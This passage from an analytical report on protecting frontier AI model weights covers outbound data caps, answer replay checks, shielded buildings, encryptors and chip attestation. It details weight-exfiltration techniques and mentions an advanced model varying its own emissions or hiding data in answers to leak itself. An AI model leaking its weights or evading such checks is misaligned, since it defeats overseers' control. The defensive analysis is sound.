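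An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient, but without access has to rely on published documents and on what current or former staff are willing to say. The estimates of SL3 may share this limitation. The Financial Times's sources, Rosen and *Closing the AI Security Gap* all arrive at about the same level. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked from separate information, but they may have relied on the same few disclosures, many of them Anthropic's. Much less detail is public about OpenAI, so its grade is harder to check.

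Anthropic could help address its own objection to the assessments by giving assessors access to its internal systems. On the day the Financial Times published its report, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have such access at AI developers so that they could assess models' capabilities and the companies' safety measures. If that access extended to weight security, assessors could check each of RAND's 262 controls. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries get companies to comply with security standards, as possible models for AI.

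Red-team tests can reveal weaknesses that both a company and its assessors have missed. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models. Although Anthropic's staff had designed the system carefully, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The test did not cover the barriers around the weights.

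The METR test was also a very small attack by RAND's standards. An OC3 operation, the kind that SL3 should stop, involves ten experienced professionals for several months. Over four months that is about 170 person-weeks, so the METR test used less than 2 percent of the effort. A developer with Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue could easily pay for a full-scale OC3 test, since RAND puts the attacker's budget at no more than $1 million. If the team failed to reach the weights, the company would have much better evidence that it meets SL3 than it has now, but it would still know little about how it would fare against a state.

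## Limiting how fast data can leave

Most security controls are meant to keep attackers out or catch them quickly, and a state may defeat both kinds. A limit on outgoing data still works after an attacker has broken in, because the weights are far larger than the answers that staff need from a model. If the only connection out of the building is slow enough, an attacker who controls every machine inside may still need months or years to copy out all the weights.

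Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, whatever method they used. The defender doesn't have to guess which unknown software flaw the attacker will exploit, which is a great advantage against an OC5 operation. But the limit only works if the attacker can't raise it or switch it off. Anyone who takes over a software limit can do that, so the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to enforce the cap.

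### Inside the Weight Enclave

The draft puts a small isolated network, the Weight Enclave, inside a larger one, the SL5 Network. Researchers do much of their work on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside world. The Weight Enclave contains the protected weights and every system that has to read them. Those systems train the model, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), run it to produce answers, and support research into its internal workings (mechanistic interpretability). Everything else, including less dangerous models, stays outside the enclave.

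To use the model, a researcher sends a prompt into the enclave from the outer network. The model writes its answer inside the enclave, where a program cuts it down to what the researcher needs before it leaves through the capped connection. The cap applies only to outbound data, so the developer can still bring in large training datasets after screening them in a separate staging area for material designed to corrupt a model.

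Some legitimate transfers are too big for the cap, such as moving the weights to an enclave in another building. The weights then have to travel on encrypted physical media, since each enclave must fit in one building and must not have a direct network link to another. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom holds the highest internal clearance. The cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so for these transfers the developer depends on its staff and guards.

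The enclave's machines may run only programs with a digital signature, which shows that the developer has tested and approved them. Otherwise, an intruder could run a program that reads the weights and disguises pieces of them as ordinary output. The cap would slow that program down, but preventing it from running is better. Approving programs one at a time is not quite enough, because several harmless operations can leak data when someone runs them in a particular order. The draft therefore also asks developers to rule out dangerous combinations, which partly depends on features of the chips.

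The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, which will annoy researchers because they won't be able to type a command, look at the result and try another. Interpretability research would probably suffer most, because it needs direct access to the weights and researchers often choose the next measurement after seeing the last one.

Developers can keep outbound traffic low by removing the model's written reasoning and sending only its conclusion, or by sending the average score on a thousand test questions instead of a thousand answers. If a system needs a lot of data from the model, they can move that system into the enclave. The model can also send out a short plan for an experiment for a less capable model on the outer network to carry out.

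How much these reductions have to achieve depends on who uses the answers. If the cap is 10 kilobytes a second and each token takes up 4 bytes, about 216 million tokens can leave each day. That is roughly 160,000 words for each of 1,000 researchers, far more than anyone can read in a day. But 10,000 copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second each would produce 2 megabytes a second, 200 times the cap. The second case matters more because Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend SL5 for a company close to fully automating AI research.

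That company would have to keep 99.5 percent of the output inside the enclave. It could do so if most of the text were reasoning that only other copies of the model there needed to read. Code for experiments would be harder to keep inside, because the draft requires models to run their experiments outside.

### How long a copy takes

The thief's waiting time follows from a simple formula:

time to copy = file size / (compression factor × outbound rate)

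The formula assumes that the thief can use the whole connection, which is the worst case for the defender. Weights can be compressed, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, confirm, so a developer should set the cap by the smallest useful copy and not by the size of the original file. For a file of 1 terabyte, the formula gives these times:

| Outbound cap | No compression | Tenfold compression |
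|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 116 days |

The file size, caps and compression factor are illustrations, not recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose a cap that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and they list the right threshold among their open questions.

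Slowing a theft helps the defender partly because a longer theft is more likely to be noticed. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a thief who needs 12 days has an 89 percent chance of finishing undetected. The chance of finishing undetected falls to 31 percent for a theft that takes 116 days and to about 1 in 100,000 for one that takes 3.2 years.

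The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the chance of detection is the same every day. A state's best operators may hide so well that the chance is close to zero after the first few days. Against them, it is safer to assume that nobody will notice and to set the cap so low that the model is out of date by the time the copy is complete. Making the copy take three years would probably be enough if the state wants the model in order to keep up in AI research. It may not be enough if the model can help design a weapon, because that ability stays dangerous even after better models appear.

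To keep the time at 3.2 years despite tenfold compression, the developer would have to lower the cap to 1 kilobyte a second. Each of the 1,000 researchers could then receive about 16,000 words a day, which is enough for reading. But that cap would leave hardly any room for automated systems that exchange data across the boundary.

### What a low cap leaves exposed

A cap on how fast data can leave protects small files less than large ones. At 10 kilobytes a second, stealing a 10-gigabyte model would take 12 days, but stealing a 200-kilobyte research memo would take 20 seconds, so a cap can do almost nothing to protect research ideas.

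A developer with several enclaves also has to cap their combined output. If three enclaves hold the same weights and each may send 10 kilobytes a second, a thief who has broken into all three can take a different third of the file from each, and needs 13 months instead of 3.2 years. An encrypted backup stored somewhere less secure can also undermine the cap, because a thief who copies it then needs only the key, which is small enough to send out almost instantly under any cap.

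The cap also covers only the connection it is installed on. It does not prevent hardware theft or leaks through radio emissions, for example, so the developer still needs guards and shielding. Thiergart and colleagues also want monitoring for data hidden in normal traffic and regular tests in which the developer tries to get data out. The cap is meant to limit the damage if all these measures fail.

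### Models that serve the public

A popular public service sends out too much text for a cap to help. If it produces a trillion tokens a day at 4 bytes each, it sends out 4 terabytes a day, four times the size of the 1-terabyte file. Any cap high enough for the service to run would also let a thief who could use all of that capacity take the file in six hours. These figures are again illustrative, but a service would have to be hundreds of times smaller for a cap on volume alone to delay a thief for months.

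Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for "alternative controls" where this is false. Their SL5 Network contains no system that the public can reach. A company that followed the draft could therefore use its best model internally but could not sell direct access to it, which would be a lot to ask of companies that depend on selling such access.

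A developer can lower the cap without selling less or shortening anyone's answers by compressing its legitimate traffic, because text is much easier to compress than weights. In the method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, a small language model on each side of the boundary predicts the next word, and only the corrections are sent. With add-ons tuned to the topic of the conversation, the method shrank chat text to about a tenth of its plainly encoded size, or very roughly 1.6 bits per token. The trillion tokens would then take up about 0.2 terabytes. With the cap lowered to match, the thief would need five days instead of six hours, which is still not nearly enough protection.

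Their more radical idea is to give customers access only to a weaker "gateway" model. The gateway drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its third step is correct. The powerful model, which stays behind the cap, answers each question with one bit, and the gateway revises its draft. If the trillion tokens made up a billion answers, the powerful model would send out 1.25 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 800 days to copy the file, or 80 with tenfold compression.

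The customers would lose most of what makes the powerful model worth paying for. Rinberg and colleagues tested Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as the gateway, with Opus 4.5 behind it, on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. With ten bits of help from Opus, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems in the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones.

Even these results overstate the method's benefit, because much of the improvement came from having Haiku reason through the problem a second time. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23 percent with Opus's replies and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the figures were 7.9 and 6.5 percent. Opus also had the correct answers in the main tests, which it would not have for a real customer's question. Raising the number of questions from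 10 to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

The gateway idea also depends on a weaker model being less dangerous to lose. If the gateway were itself worth stealing, it would need a strict cap too, and the developer would face the original problem again.

### Checking the answers on their way out

Another approach checks that the model really wrote the text being sent out, without limiting its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for cases where an attacker controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

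Their proposal relies on a model's answers being much less random than they look. A model chooses each token partly by chance, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, it should write almost the same answer again, though small rounding differences still change a few tokens. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the text had only one possible continuation at about 95 percent of points. The figure was 99.8 percent on a Llama model that they ran themselves.

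The developer logs every prompt and answer that passes through the service, along with the seed and the exact model version. A separate, isolated server replays a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model. It scores each token by how likely an untampered run with that seed would have been to produce it. If too many tokens are unlikely, the security team investigates. Replaying an answer takes less compute than generating it did, because the server can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token.

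The random sample can be quite small. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those messages. To include at least 100 with the same confidence, the server has to check 12,460 messages, which is still very few for a service that answers millions of questions a day.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scoring on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (weights), using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker avoiding suspicion could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity to carry hidden data, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, a 1-terabyte model whose service sends out about a terabyte a day would take over 200 days to steal instead of one. The 0.5 percent is a calculated ceiling on what the accepted tokens could carry, so a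 real attacker would probably get less.

The rate of false alarms is less clear because the paper gives two figures. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. If a developer replayed 1 percent of a trillion tokens a day, the first figure would mean up to 100 million false alarms a day and the second about one million. Either would be too many for staff to check one by one, so the developer would need a rule for combining the scores by user, machine or time period. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave that rule to the developer because it depends on how the attacker spreads out the theft.

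The slowdown also helps less for a very large service. For the service that sends out 4 terabytes a day, it would lengthen the theft from six hours to about 50 days, or to five days if the thief could compress the weights tenfold. It works only against a thief who is trying to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind setting off an alarm can send at full speed and hope to finish before anyone reacts. A developer could prevent this by holding back every answer until the server has checked it, but the developer would then have to replay all the traffic, and customers would wait longer.

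The scheme needs several other parts of the system to be trustworthy even though the attacker controls the main server:

- The checking server has to run the right code, and it must not become a way out for the weights itself.
- The logs have to contain every answer exactly as it was sent, and nobody may alter them afterwards.
- The attacker must not be able to predict or influence which answers the server will check.
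- The seeds must come from a source that the attacker cannot control, since anyone who can choose them can use the choice to send a message.
- No data may leave by another route, such as the timing of the answers or a stolen disk.

The paper's main threat model allows outside attackers to choose the seeds, but its appendix on trust assumptions rules this out. A developer would be wise to follow the appendix and stop customers from setting seeds.

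An OC5 operation has years to attack these assumptions, and a state that has already taken over the main server may well be able to reach the logs too. The checking server is easier to defend because it can be slow and simple, and it can run on separate equipment under a different team. It holds another copy of the weights, but it only has to send out a verdict on each sample, so its own cap on outgoing data can be extremely low.

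Replaying answers also gives no protection if the model itself leaks the weights. If it had learned to hide data in its answers, the trusted copy would do the same, and the two texts would match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases in which a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

Nobody has published a test of the scheme on a frontier model. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up a service by having a small model draft the text and the large one check it. Rinberg and colleagues expect their method to work with speculative decoding after some changes, although certain versions would give a thief more room to hide data.

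### What developers could install soon

Almost none of these measures need new AI chips. A hardware cap is a piece of network equipment at the boundary, and the programs that shorten answers, the checking server and the gateway model can all run on machines developers already have. Signed code is a partial exception. Developers can already make their machines reject unapproved programs, but the SL5 draft calls for the AI chip itself to reject unsigned code even when an attacker controls the computer around it.

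By May 2025, Anthropic's software limits could already block traffic that looked like an attempt to copy weights. But the company expected to lower the limits only "over time" to the point where stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It also found that it had to learn how data was leaving its internal systems. This work probably takes most of the time, because before a company can set a low cap, it has to find every stream of outgoing data and then shrink it, move it into the enclave or shut it down.

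Thiergart and colleagues give no separate lead time for the cap. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, if they have prepared the slow parts in advance. A hardware cap seems realistic within about a year for a single cluster running a model that only staff use, so a company that started now could have one by the end of 2027. The company could install the cap before it had a building that meets the SL5 standard, but the cap would then protect only against theft over the network.

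For a model sold to millions of people, developers could start replaying samples of its answers on a similar schedule, and they should, because the check would also catch faults in the service. But the published methods would either delay a state's theft of the weights by only days or weeks at the largest scale, or leave customers with a much weaker model.

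## Buildings and networks

A developer that caps outbound data still needs guards and shielding, which depend on the building, and buildings are slow to change. Thiergart and colleagues give facility construction as an example of a measure that companies must plan years ahead.

### Rooms built for intelligence secrets

American officials handle the government's most sensitive intelligence in rooms called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are governed by Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical specifications. Thiergart and colleagues apply a suitable part of these rules to AI. They divide a company's premises into Red Zones, which contain all the protected network's equipment and must follow the ICD 705 rules, and Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information.

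A researcher in San Francisco using a protected model in a distant data centre has to work in an office that is also a Red Zone, normally without windows and always without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. If 1,000 researchers need ten square metres each, the company has to build 10,000 square metres of these offices as well as the data centre.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Openings for air, power and fire suppression must not leave gaps in it. People enter through mantraps, small chambers with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Fences, building access checks and controlled areas around the zone give guards more chances to notice an intruder before they reach it.

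Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. After an alarm, guards must respond within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within five minutes if they are not. A running server is hard to treat as a locked container, so a data centre would probably have to meet the five-minute limit. A site far from a town would then need its own guards day and night.

TEMPEST is the American government's name for its work on leaks through radio waves and similar emissions, and how to prevent them. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around each Red Zone and equipment that prevents anyone from working out the computers' activity from the power line. Machines in the Weight Enclave that process protected models also need shielded racks, which are metal cabinets that weaken radio waves by 100 decibels (dB) at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz.

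A rack with 100 dB of shielding lets out one ten-billionth of the signal's power. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so an eavesdropper who could read an unshielded rack from a kilometre away would have to come within about a centimetre of the shielded one. At 60 dB, the distance would be about a metre. These figures are rough, especially for the lowest frequencies, but they help answer whether the racks need the full 100 dB, which Thiergart and colleagues leave open. A rack with less shielding might be enough against an eavesdropper in a van at the fence. It would protect less against a receiver hidden in the next cabinet, which matters because an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send messages.

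Bastille, which sells equipment for detecting wireless signals, argues that shielding a whole data centre is impractical because seals degrade and utilities need openings. It benefits if customers buy detection equipment instead, but both problems are real. They are one reason to shield the racks as well as the building. If one in a hundred rack doors has a worn seal in a hall with 2,000 racks, 20 racks leak signals that only the building's shield contains.

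Repairs make this harder. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes AI data centres so dense that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each repair opens a shielded door and brings people close to the weights. A company could instead leave broken machines in place and have its software work around them. If a site with 100,000 chips lost one every hour and technicians came once a month, about 730 chips, or 0.7 percent, would be idle by the time of each visit. That loss is small, provided that the software can work around the failures. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failure can otherwise halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

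### What an existing data centre can add

The AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the think tank IAPS. The paper draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

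Thiergart and colleagues do not sort their requirements by whether a company can add them later, but what each involves suggests a rough order:

| Requirement | Adding it to an existing data centre |
|---|---|
| Two encryptors on each link between sites | Easy, since they are boxes at the edge of the building |
| Sensors, guards and fences | Usually possible, though a five-minute response may need a guard post on site |
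| Mantraps | Usually possible if the entrances have room |
| Air gap | Possible, but all work that relies on the internet has to move or change |
| Shielded racks | Possible if the hall's floor, power and cooling suit them |
| Continuous enclosure | Difficult, since builders have to seal every wall, floor, ceiling, duct and pipe |
| Shielding and power conditioning for the whole building | Best designed in, as the draft asks "to the maximum extent practicable" |
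| Location and layout of the site | Mostly fixed |

The difficult items involve the building's shell, and work on the shell would probably mean shutting down the hall. Suppose a hall contains $10 billion of chips that stay useful for five years. Closing it for six months would waste about $1 billion of chip value, not counting construction costs. The company would do better to put the protected model in a new building and use the old hall for less dangerous work.

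Retrofitting an existing data centre may be a cheaper way to reduce some leaks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers such measures, but their purpose is to let an outside party check what a data centre is running without learning its secrets. Defences that worked for such checks might also make weights harder to steal, but they would not turn an ordinary hall into a Red Zone.

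### An air gap that spans several cities

The SL5 Network has an air gap, but it may join several data centres and offices. The links between them can run for hundreds of kilometres through places the company does not control, so it has to assume that a state will tap them. An inline encryptor at the edge of each site encrypts everything that leaves and decrypts what arrives. Calling this an air gap stretches the term, because the encryptors are connected to an outside cable. If an encryptor has a flaw, an attacker with access to the cable may be able to get into the network.

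Thiergart and colleagues therefore require at least two encryptors in series from different suppliers, following a "Rule of Two" that the NSA uses for classified networks. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of breaking each product, the chance of breaking both would be 1 percent. As with RAND's security layers, this holds only if the products are independent, which they are not if they share a chip or cryptographic software. If a company uses the same pair on every link, an attacker who breaks that pair also gains access to every link.

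The second encryptor makes the link less reliable. Each end needs two boxes, and if any of the four fails, the link has to stop, since letting traffic through unencrypted would defeat the purpose. If each box works 99.9 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, twice as long as with one box at each end. Spare equipment would help, but the draft lists how to arrange it safely as an open question.

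The draft requires encryptors that meet Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic equipment. Government agencies and their contractors can get "Type 1" encryptors, which the NSA certifies to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether commercial-grade encryptors are good enough against the strongest states.

They also require physical protection for cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. That means hardened conduit with alarms, which a company can lay between two neighbouring buildings but which would be impractical between Texas and California. The draft's overview describes this protection as a measure for nearby connections, while the detailed control applies it to all such traffic. A later version will have to specify how to protect long links instead.

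An air gap also has to cover connections that people forget, such as management networks. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its settings or install firmware remotely. It has its own network and works even when the main operating system is off. Guo and Tomlinson note that attackers who take over the controller can sometimes get into the main system, and IAPS lists management networks among the routes by which weights could leave.

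The power, cooling and fire suppression systems raise a similar problem. Several Red Zones may share them, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how strictly to separate them.

### Training one model at several sites

One site can run short of power, cooling or space, so developers have good reason to spread a training run over several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that the sites can train a model together in nearly real time. The SL5 draft rules out such training by limiting each Weight Enclave to one building and banning direct links between enclaves.

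The conflict comes from how training works. In a common method, each site processes different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each weight. The sites average their gradients, apply the result and start the next step. Each exchange is therefore about as large as the weight file.

Training a model across sites requires the kind of high-bandwidth connection that an outbound cap is meant to prevent. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange of gradients is 2 terabytes. If the sites exchange gradients every ten seconds, their link has to carry 200 gigabytes a second. A cap of 10 kilobytes a second is 20 million times lower, and a single exchange through it would take more than six years. Exchanging once a day would reduce the required rate by a factor of 8,640, but compression would still have to shrink each gradient more than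 2,000 times.

That leaves the encrypted disks that the draft allows for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of several sites that run reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, may suit this arrangement better than other training because each site can generate attempts without the others.

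A 2-terabyte disk delivered daily carries as much data as a connection of 23 megabytes a second, so the volume is manageable, but the delay is a problem. A 90-day run would have 90 exchanges instead of nearly 800,000, and the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges. According to the draft, training across sites may prove infeasible under its rules. Two sites that each sent one disk a day would also make 180 deliveries over the run. A stolen disk is useless without its key, but the company would have to protect the keys just as well and keep them apart from the disks.

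The draft leaves open whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the deliveries. That caution seems right against an OC5 operation, which may have years to corrupt a supplier. The argument for allowing links is that the data goes only to another enclave and an eavesdropper on the cable would see only encrypted traffic, but this protection rests entirely on the encryptors. A state that had broken both products on a link, or stolen their keys, could record a full copy of the model the next time the sites exchanged weights, because a fast link would lack the backstop that the cap provides.

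Developers might avoid the problem by training across ordinary sites first and moving the model into an enclave later. The draft's rules may permit this, since they cover only models that pass a capability threshold the company sets. But a state with enough chips could steal the partly trained model before the move and finish the training itself, and a later move would leave it less training to do.

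The other option is one very large site. The draft confines an enclave to a "single physical facility", which most naturally means one building but might include a campus whose buildings are joined by protected conduit. A campus would allow much larger training runs, though it would have a longer perimeter to guard, and the electricity supply would still limit its size. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a policy proposal, calls for many clusters of a gigawatt or more and for radically faster environmental permits, which suggests that a company cannot simply choose to put everything in one place.

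### RAND's data centre for finished models

A facility that only runs trained models avoids the training problem. In August 2026, RAND published a design for such a facility, which it calls a secure inference data centre. RAND describes it as an SL5 facility that companies can build today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, RAND had said that nobody could yet reach SL5. The two statements are compatible because the newer one is about a building that does much less than a developer's usual data centre.

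The design divides the facility into isolated partitions connected by data diodes, which are devices that physically allow data to travel only one way, for instance because one side has a light source and the other has only a sensor. An attacker can send a malicious prompt through the inbound diode but get nothing back through it. The facility delivers answers through a separate outbound diode, which nobody can use to send commands in.

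The two diodes together still form a loop, because every useful service takes in questions and sends out answers. An attacker might hide instructions in a prompt and collect stolen data from the reply. The components that pass messages between partitions therefore have to handle them exactly as intended. RAND proposes formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, instead of testing a sample. Such proofs are practical for small programs and circuits that rarely change, which helps explain why RAND keeps features to a minimum and the software fixed. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so a verified circuit can still leak data through its radio emissions if the specification omits them.

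Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices when they planned an AI data centre that states could not steal from, as described in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They listed the steps the facility had to carry out, removed every step and feature it could do without, and worked out what constraints the rest needed. Their design is a custom facility with intermittent service, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on site.

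They also say that the usual approach, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, has "limited upside". This is a fair challenge to the SL5 draft, which adds requirements to an existing catalogue of controls. But Thiergart and colleagues need a site where people can still train and study models, so they cannot remove as much. The slides report no tests, and their only outside praise comes from unnamed executives, so they are better evidence of how designers think than of how well the design would resist a state.

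RAND's claim that the technology exists is believable for the separate parts, since data diodes and formally verified components are already in use elsewhere. It is less believable for the complete facility, since RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. Until someone builds a prototype and a strong team attacks it, "SL5" describes the level of security the designers intend.

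Even if the facility works as designed, it would suit few of a developer's current activities. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the limits on connectivity, software and access make it unsuitable for general use. An intelligence agency could submit documents in the evening and collect the analysis in the morning. Emergency services would need faster answers than Comer and Young's intermittent design guarantees. Limited connectivity would degrade a consumer service, and a developer that changes its models every few weeks would have to bring each version in under strict controls.

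The main case for SL5 is a company whose models do AI research. Such a company could keep the model that plans experiments in a secure inference data centre and run the experiments on ordinary clusters outside. But it could not use the secure data centre to train the next model, which is the purpose of the research.

### Protecting one site or one model

A secure building protects a model only if no copy exists elsewhere. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from a secure site within two years and a 60 percent chance of stealing them from an ordinary one. If both sites hold the weights and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 64 percent. Removing the ordinary site's copy would lower that chance to 10 percent, whereas making the secure site perfect would lower it only to 60 percent.

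Most copies come from training. Hardware fails often, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which record the state of a run so that it can resume. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A run that saved one every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints. If a company trained a model at an SL3 site and then moved it to RAND's facility, the earlier copies would already have been exposed. To benefit fully from the secure facility, the company has to train the model there or at another site with the same protection.

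Keeping the weights at a single secure site would still leave research ideas exposed. RAND's framework for protecting those ideas lists 44 attack vectors, and securing the weights does little to stop a spy from recruiting an engineer. The site's value therefore depends on whether the rival lacks ideas or chips. Protecting the weights is worth a great deal against a state that knows the methods but lacks the chips for the training run.

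The state could also take an older model from a less protected site. If that model is six months behind, securing the newest one delays the state by at most about six months, or less if the state can improve the older model quickly. That delay may still be valuable during rapid progress, but it ends if the company later releases an equally capable model through its ordinary data centres.

Protecting a single model works best when few people use it and the company never intends to sell it, as with a model trained specially for offensive hacking or for research on dangerous pathogens. The company could do all the specialised training, testing and use in one building, and keep every checkpoint there. The general model it started from might still be stolen elsewhere, but the thief would have to repeat the specialised training. Building one such site would also teach the company and its contractors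 how to build a larger one.

### A standard that does not exist yet

A company that ordered an SL5 building today would have trouble specifying exactly what to build. There is no established standard made for the purpose, according to three analyses that cover different parts of AI data centre security.

| Analysis | What it covers | What it leaves out | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Tomlinson, for NIST | Computers, storage, access and management systems | Buildings, power and cooling, supply chain, staff | Security guidelines based on NIST's work for supercomputers |
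| Foundation for American Innovation | Training sites with one owner and one user | Shared sites, and sites that serve customers | Additions to NIST's existing catalogue of controls |
| IAPS | Planning, construction and operation of data centres | How developers build and deploy models | A new standard in phases, from current best practice up to protection against states |

NIST is the most likely of the three to produce something official, since the government's AI Action Plan calls for standards for high-security AI data centres. But its draft, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its power and cooling systems to a related project. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data centre standards rarely include enough protection against radio leaks, except for classified environments.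 An architect therefore has to turn to the intelligence agencies' rules.

Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may also require an updated ICD 705 and additions for AI data centres. The programme of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a talk by the SL5 Task Force on such an addition, called "AI705". Until that addition is settled, builders have to guess about several expensive details, including how much each rack must block and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Always choosing the stricter option is safe but may waste money, while choosing the weaker one may leave a building that nobody can upgrade.

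The analyses also differ on what defenders can do inside the data centre. Guo and Tomlinson recommend strong monitoring and a "zero trust" approach, which repeatedly checks that every user, device and program has permission. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that monitoring methods from ordinary business networks can keep up. Most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips at very high speed, and the connections have no points where a security system could inspect it.

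The SL5 draft relies less on such inspection because it uses signed code and an outbound cap, so the defender doesn't have to understand every message between chips. This approach seems more promising for stopping theft, but it does less against sabotage, because an attacker can alter a training run without sending anything out.

### Time and money

Thiergart and colleagues don't say how much a building that meets their draft would cost or how long it would take to build. But a company can meet their goal of a six-month switch to SL5 only if the building already exists. A company that commits in January 2027 and wants to finish by the end of 2028 has 24 months. The switch takes six, which leaves 18 for design, permits, construction and testing. If the company aims for the end of 2029, it has 30 months for that work.

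Eighteen months looks too short for a large site with no design, land or power connection, and even 30 months would be ambitious if permits are slow. A smaller building on a campus that already has power is more realistic. The developer could redesign one hall before construction starts, give it a continuous shield and few openings, and install the alarms and special racks later. But developers often rent their data centres, in which case the landlord has to agree to the changes before the plans are final.

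Money is less likely to be the obstacle. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027. If the enclosure, shielding and guards added $5 billion to the cost of one large site, that would be 0.5 percent of $1 trillion. IAPS argues that companies still tend to spend too little on preventing theft because they bear only part of the harm. It also expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

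The government certifies that a finished SCIF meets the rules, but the SL5 draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its building. Not having to wait for government inspectors could save time if many companies wanted certification at once. But it also lets a company under pressure to open a site approve its own work, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate would provide meaningful assurance. A company could let its own officer certify the building provisionally and invite government inspectors during construction, before the walls hide the shielding.

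## Chips and their supply chain

A developer can encrypt its weights in storage and on the way to a data centre, but an AI chip has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. The decrypted weights stay in the chips' memory while the model runs, which for a popular model is day and night. A guarded building and an air gap keep most attackers away from those chips, but they don't stop an intruder who already controls the machines or a dishonest repair technician.

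A large model also needs several chips at once. According to NVIDIA, each of its new Rubin chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least four. Each chip can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 3.6 terabytes a second, so a file that would take years to leave the building over a capped connection could cross a link inside the rack in less than a second.

### From encrypted arrival to encrypted exit

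An AI chip, or accelerator, normally works under the control of a host, an ordinary processor that loads programs and moves data. An attacker who takes over the host can usually read the accelerator's memory too. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in the Weight Enclave to keep the weights secret even from someone who controls the host, taps the wires between chips, or attacks the hardware itself.

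This protection begins before any weights arrive. Each accelerator contains a root of trust, a small protected circuit with a secret key that the host can't read. The manufacturer puts the key there, for example by burning microscopic fuses. When the accelerator starts up, it checks that its firmware (built-in software) carries the manufacturer's signature. It then records what it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. The system that holds the weights checks this signed record, called an attestation, before sending anything.

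The weights then go through five steps:

1. The sender encrypts the weights for that particular accelerator, so the host passes on data it can't read.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the part of its memory that will hold the weights. This is memory isolation, and even an administrator with full control of the host can't undo it.
3. The accelerator decrypts the weights and starts computing.
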